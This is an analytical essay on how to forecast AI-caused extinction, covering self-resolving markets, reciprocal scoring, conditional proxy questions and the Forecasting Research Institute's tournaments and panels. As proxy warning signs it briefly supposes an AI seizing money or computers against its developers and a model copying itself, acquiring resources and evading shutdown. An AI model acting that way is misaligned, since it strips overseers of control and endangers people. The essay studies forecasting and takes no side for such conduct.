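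In the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues answer the objection about bias by arguing that their panellists, who are superforecasters, have been well calibrated on a wide range of subjects and so shouldn't be expected to give biased answers. This is reasonable for elections, but no record of resolved questions can show that superforecasters are unbiased about extinction, and the COVID-19 forecasts show that they can share a large error. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%.

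Private information presents a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, the chance that they all miss it rises to 61%. Even if someone finds it, most of the team must also find it convincing before the median moves very far.

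Karger and colleagues propose discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges reward the best written explanations. These precautions are sensible, and the explanations may be the most useful for extinction forecasts because a judge can assess an argument without knowing the outcome.

They would discourage collusion by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions and using more than two teams. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues that shows the risk. It tested a simpler method, which paid players according to how their reports compared with others'. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people on a fixed wage were more truthful. But the game was easy to manipulate, the players had many rounds to learn, and the fixed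 wage had an advantage because telling the truth took no effort.

### Markets that resolve themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs neither an outcome nor a second group. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.

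Most traders earn money by improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was p, the trader's is q and the last one is r, the payment is proportional to

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the expected gain in log score if r is the true probability. Someone who raises a forecast of extinction from 2% to 5% gains 0.064 if the last trader says 10%, and loses 0.012 if the last trader says 2%. Traders who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, whereas under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who agree without effort can earn the full prize.

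The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so is normally the best informed. But earlier traders can influence the last forecast, which decides their pay. Under this formula, agreeing on a confident forecast pays more than agreeing on an uncertain one, so traders have a reason to exaggerate and hope that others follow. Srinivasan and colleagues counter this by paying a flat fee to the last k traders and scoring everyone else against someone at least k places later. If k is large enough, the later traders' own information outweighs the exaggeration, and reporting honestly is the best strategy for any trader who expects the others to do the same.

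The number of later traders needed, k, depends on how much each trader knows. Suppose every trader has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 later traders are enough to keep a trader's best prediction of the last forecast within one percentage point of the trader's own belief. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the number rises to 461. Clues about extinction are probably weak, and an error of one percentage point is large when the forecast is 1%.

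The proof also requires that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start with the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent given the true answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises concerns about the shared starting beliefs and two further assumptions, that traders don't care about the outcome and that their forecasts don't affect it. All three are doubtful for extinction, because forecasters disagree about AI from the start, they want to survive, and some hope that a high forecast will persuade governments to act.

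Such people might try to manipulate the market. If it simply paid out at the closing price, they could push the price wherever they liked, and nobody would be reliably rewarded for pushing it back. Random closing limits the damage. If 10 of 100 traders are manipulators and arrive in random order, one of them will make the last forecast about 10% of the time. But a manipulator who comes last loses nothing by lying, because the last traders receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts, which would also reduce a single manipulator's influence.

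Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work, but researchers have tested cruder versions of their method. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will take the question at face value and bet as if the truth would decide their pay, because the question's wording is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. In their laboratory experiment, people traded much as they would on an ordinary market.

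A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets: A Comparative Study*, also found practically equal accuracy. According to Lehmann, the participants saw balls drawn from an urn and bet play money on the share of black ones, and few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. They may not have realised that their market differed from an ordinary one. Lehmann also describes a smaller experiment with 78 people by Slamka and colleagues (2012), in which three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and none beat chance on yes/no questions.

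The urn is also a very favourable case, because each draw gives traders evidence about the true answer, whereas traders in an extinction market learn mostly what other people think. Honest early forecasts would still earn a reward if evidence of danger built up gradually and later traders took it into account. But if the catastrophe came without warning, later traders would know no more than earlier ones.

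Papers from 2026 extend these designs but do not remove this problem. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market in which a random draw picks the winning side, with a probability equal to the closing price, and argues that participants would come to share their information openly. *Evidence Markets* (2026) considers paying people for evidence as well as forecasts, but finds that the usual guarantees of honesty do not straightforwardly apply when the people who check the evidence also trade.

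### Predicting what forecasters will say later

Another proposal is to ask people what forecasters will say in five years about the chance of extinction by 2100. Those forecasters will have more evidence, and someone who believes the chance is 10% today should expect to believe 10% on average after seeing that evidence. Like Yudkowsky's early-cancelled market, this method rewards people for predicting later opinions, even if those opinions are wrong. Someone paid in October 2024 to predict Metaculus's August 2025 forecast for AI and near extinction should have said 22%, whatever the true probability was.

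Alexander discusses linking several markets in a chain to forecast distant questions, such as whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. A market in 2095 would predict the answer, a market in 2090 would predict the price of the 2095 market, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to lock up money for more than five years. Traders could bet on which range the next price will fall in, which would make even a small advantage in knowledge worth trading on.

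The chain fails for extinction because each market can pay out only if people survive to the next one. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% over 75 years, spread evenly, and the chain has only one link. After five years of survival, forecasters would put the remaining risk at 9.4%, so people should predict 9.4% today, which is only slightly too low. But if four of the ten percentage points fell within the first five years, as someone who expects dangerous AI soon might believe, people should predict 6.3%.

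With fifteen links, almost all of the risk disappears from today's price. Honest traders in the last market would report only the risk for the final five years, about 0.7%. Traders in the market before it would be paid only if humanity survived to see that price, so they would also predict 0.7%, as would traders in every earlier market, including today's. If the traders in the last market cared only about money, they would pay nothing for a "yes", and today's price would be zero.

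## What proxy and conditional questions have shown

Every market in that chain is still about extinction, directly or through a later price. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting a proxy, an event that people would live to see and that would make extinction look more or less likely. One example is an AI system taking control of money or computers against its developers' wishes. Forecasters estimate the chance of this warning sign, then the chance of extinction if it appears and if it doesn't.

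Suppose Ruth gives the warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. She puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 30% if it appears and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

In 2030 she gets a score for the 20%, but she never gets one for the 30% or the 5%, because these are still forecasts of extinction. Sam agrees with her about the chance of the sign but not about what the sign would mean.

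| Forecaster | Warning sign | Extinction with it | Extinction without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Sam | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Whatever happens, Ruth and Sam will get the same score in 2030, and they will still disagree tenfold about extinction.

Ruth's numbers also don't mean that the warning sign would cause extinction. It might only reveal that developers had lost control of their systems, which would be just as dangerous if nobody noticed. If a government banned the tests that reveal the sign, her estimate would not fall to 5%.

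### Finding informative questions

A proxy is useful only if its answer would change people's minds about extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would change their estimate, whether or not those events would themselves cause extinction.

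The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate how much, on average, learning the answer to each question would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. An alarming event scores poorly on this measure if the forecaster thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Learning whether Ruth's warning sign occurs would remove about 14% of the uncertainty, measured as entropy.

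The best real question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively, removed 6.34% of the uncertainty. The best one resolving by 2030, about AI systems preventing many people from voting, travelling or using their money, removed 3.55%. The researchers also tested ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, none of which removed more than 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

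This comparison was fairly easy to win, because people write questions for forecasting sites about whatever interests them, and the researchers left out any that asked directly about extinction by AI. The results also depend on eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and they disagreed widely. For every question, at least one of them thought they would learn little or nothing from the answer.

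Even a very informative answer might not settle the argument. If AI systems started to prevent many people from voting or travelling, the superforecasters expected to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by about 13, and a separate group of 11 experts expected to multiply theirs by about 2. These changes would raise the superforecasters' average from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' average from 16.8% to about 32%. The experts' average would then be about 10 times the superforecasters', down from 67 times, but the gap in percentage points would widen.

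### Why the gap stays open

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute the changes to the arguments they had heard.

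The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers might narrow their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

Ruth and Sam's forecasts show why it is hard to do better. They are now 9 percentage points apart. The gap will grow to 27 points if the warning sign appears and shrink to 4.5 if it doesn't. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of those outcomes, the average gap is still 9 points. Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely that answer is, and the groups' forecasts for 2030 explained little of their disagreement about 2100.

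One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed it in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%. They would then raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

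Despite these differences, the groups' forecasts were close on some questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

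All eight superforecasters who assessed the questions in *Conditional Trees* had taken part in this collaboration, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what would change sceptics' minds.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Markets on smaller AI disasters, where survivors could still collect their winnings, are a different kind of proxy. A reader could extrapolate from these markets' prices to the probability of extinction by assuming a power law, under which every thousandfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor.

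If a market gives a 20% chance that AI will kill at least a thousand people in one disaster, the estimate for extinction depends heavily on the price of a second market on whether AI will kill at least a million in one disaster.

| At least 1,000 deaths | At least 1 million deaths | Implied chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.02% |

Moving one price by three percentage points changes the result about 25-fold, and Manifold's prices on nearly identical questions have differed by more than three points.

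The power law is also doubtful. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a trend based on current AI would be a poor guide to the future technology that people fear. The smaller disasters that forecasters expect also look different from extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes.

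Some of these forecasters thought such events would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything much worse happened. If so, the risk of extinction would be lower than the power law implies. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI able to kill 5% of humanity would usually kill everyone, the risk would be higher.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine short-term questions with forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the main questions about extinction and other catastrophes, and a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions.

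Karger told Rodriguez that the organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy on short-term questions in 2024 and 2030, under a proper scoring rule. For long-term risks, they paid people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, a form of reciprocal scoring. They also offered bonuses to people who made good predictions of this kind and wrote persuasive explanations. They paid nothing for people's own forecasts of extinction, which the institute mainly reports.

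The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the medians for all causes, and Karger gave the other medians in the interview. The experts in each single-cause row are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
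| Death of 10% of humanity within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Death of 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The superforecasters' 1% matches Metaculus's forecast for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters had no points to gain by giving a low number, which suggests that the lack of a reward for correctly predicting extinction is not the main reason Metaculus's forecast is low.

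Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion. But the tournament was an imperfect test of persuasion. According to a comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. The people in the later adversarial collaboration worked together much more closely, but they barely converged either.

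The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This might reflect good judgement, but people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is close to the median can predict the median without special insight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These participants' forecasts were also extreme, but only over the long range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. The same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right that the danger lies beyond the next few years.

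The way the organisers asked for probabilities may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this. In the interview, Karger said researchers don't yet know how best to ask people about very small probabilities.

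### What the first 38 answers revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
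| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But they aren't independent, because faster general progress in AI would raise all four, so the evidence is much weaker.

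Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The groups' median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. Predicting no change would also be correct about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

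The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and people's estimates of long-term risks, so a reader can't use these scores to choose between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%. But with only 38 questions on many subjects, luck affects the scores and could hide a modest correlation, so the result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to estimating extinction risk.

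The four AI results are a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress. How much this should change an estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain it would and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. But if AI arrived decades earlier than they expected, it would have more time to cause a catastrophe before 2100, so they should probably raise their estimate by more.

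### The dispute over policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They consider how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic. Insurers use the frequency of similar past events, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, which a sceptic might accept if the forecaster had a good record.

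Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The second could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

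These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, for example with questions about deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger wants to use such questions to study low-probability forecasts. But researchers could not show that someone who is accurate about bee stings is also accurate about AI, so the lack of precedent is the stronger objection.

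Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason they give is that people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it. This is plausible, and in the tournament 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their other reason is that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, but this doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. They add that superforecasters deserve the most trust, if anyone does, because earlier research had found them more accurate than experts, but the 2025 results weaken that argument.

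Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had also worked on the tournament, argued in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted with the reply, these probabilities complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress. So far, scoring has made forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress but not about extinction.

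A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected more directly that they rely on a judgement about existential risk while considering that risk too uncertain to estimate. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. Governments can't avoid such judgements, since allowing development to continue also depends on a view of the danger, but they don't have to express that view as a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability.

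### How expert panels changed their forecasts in 2026

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents rated AI on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

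The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them narrowed by about half. But people who rate AI as more important don't necessarily think it is more dangerous, and most people in both groups expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

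The same survey included a question about when AGI will arrive, which resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. Both groups gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Like a self-resolving market, the question rewards forecasters for predicting opinions, although future panellists will at least have real AI systems to judge.

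The panellists may still be underestimating the speed of progress. They also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

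The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups of experts are different, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The panellists will learn in 2030 how fast AI progressed, but these forecasts can't be scored until much later. At least one of them never will be, because progress can't be both slow and rapid.
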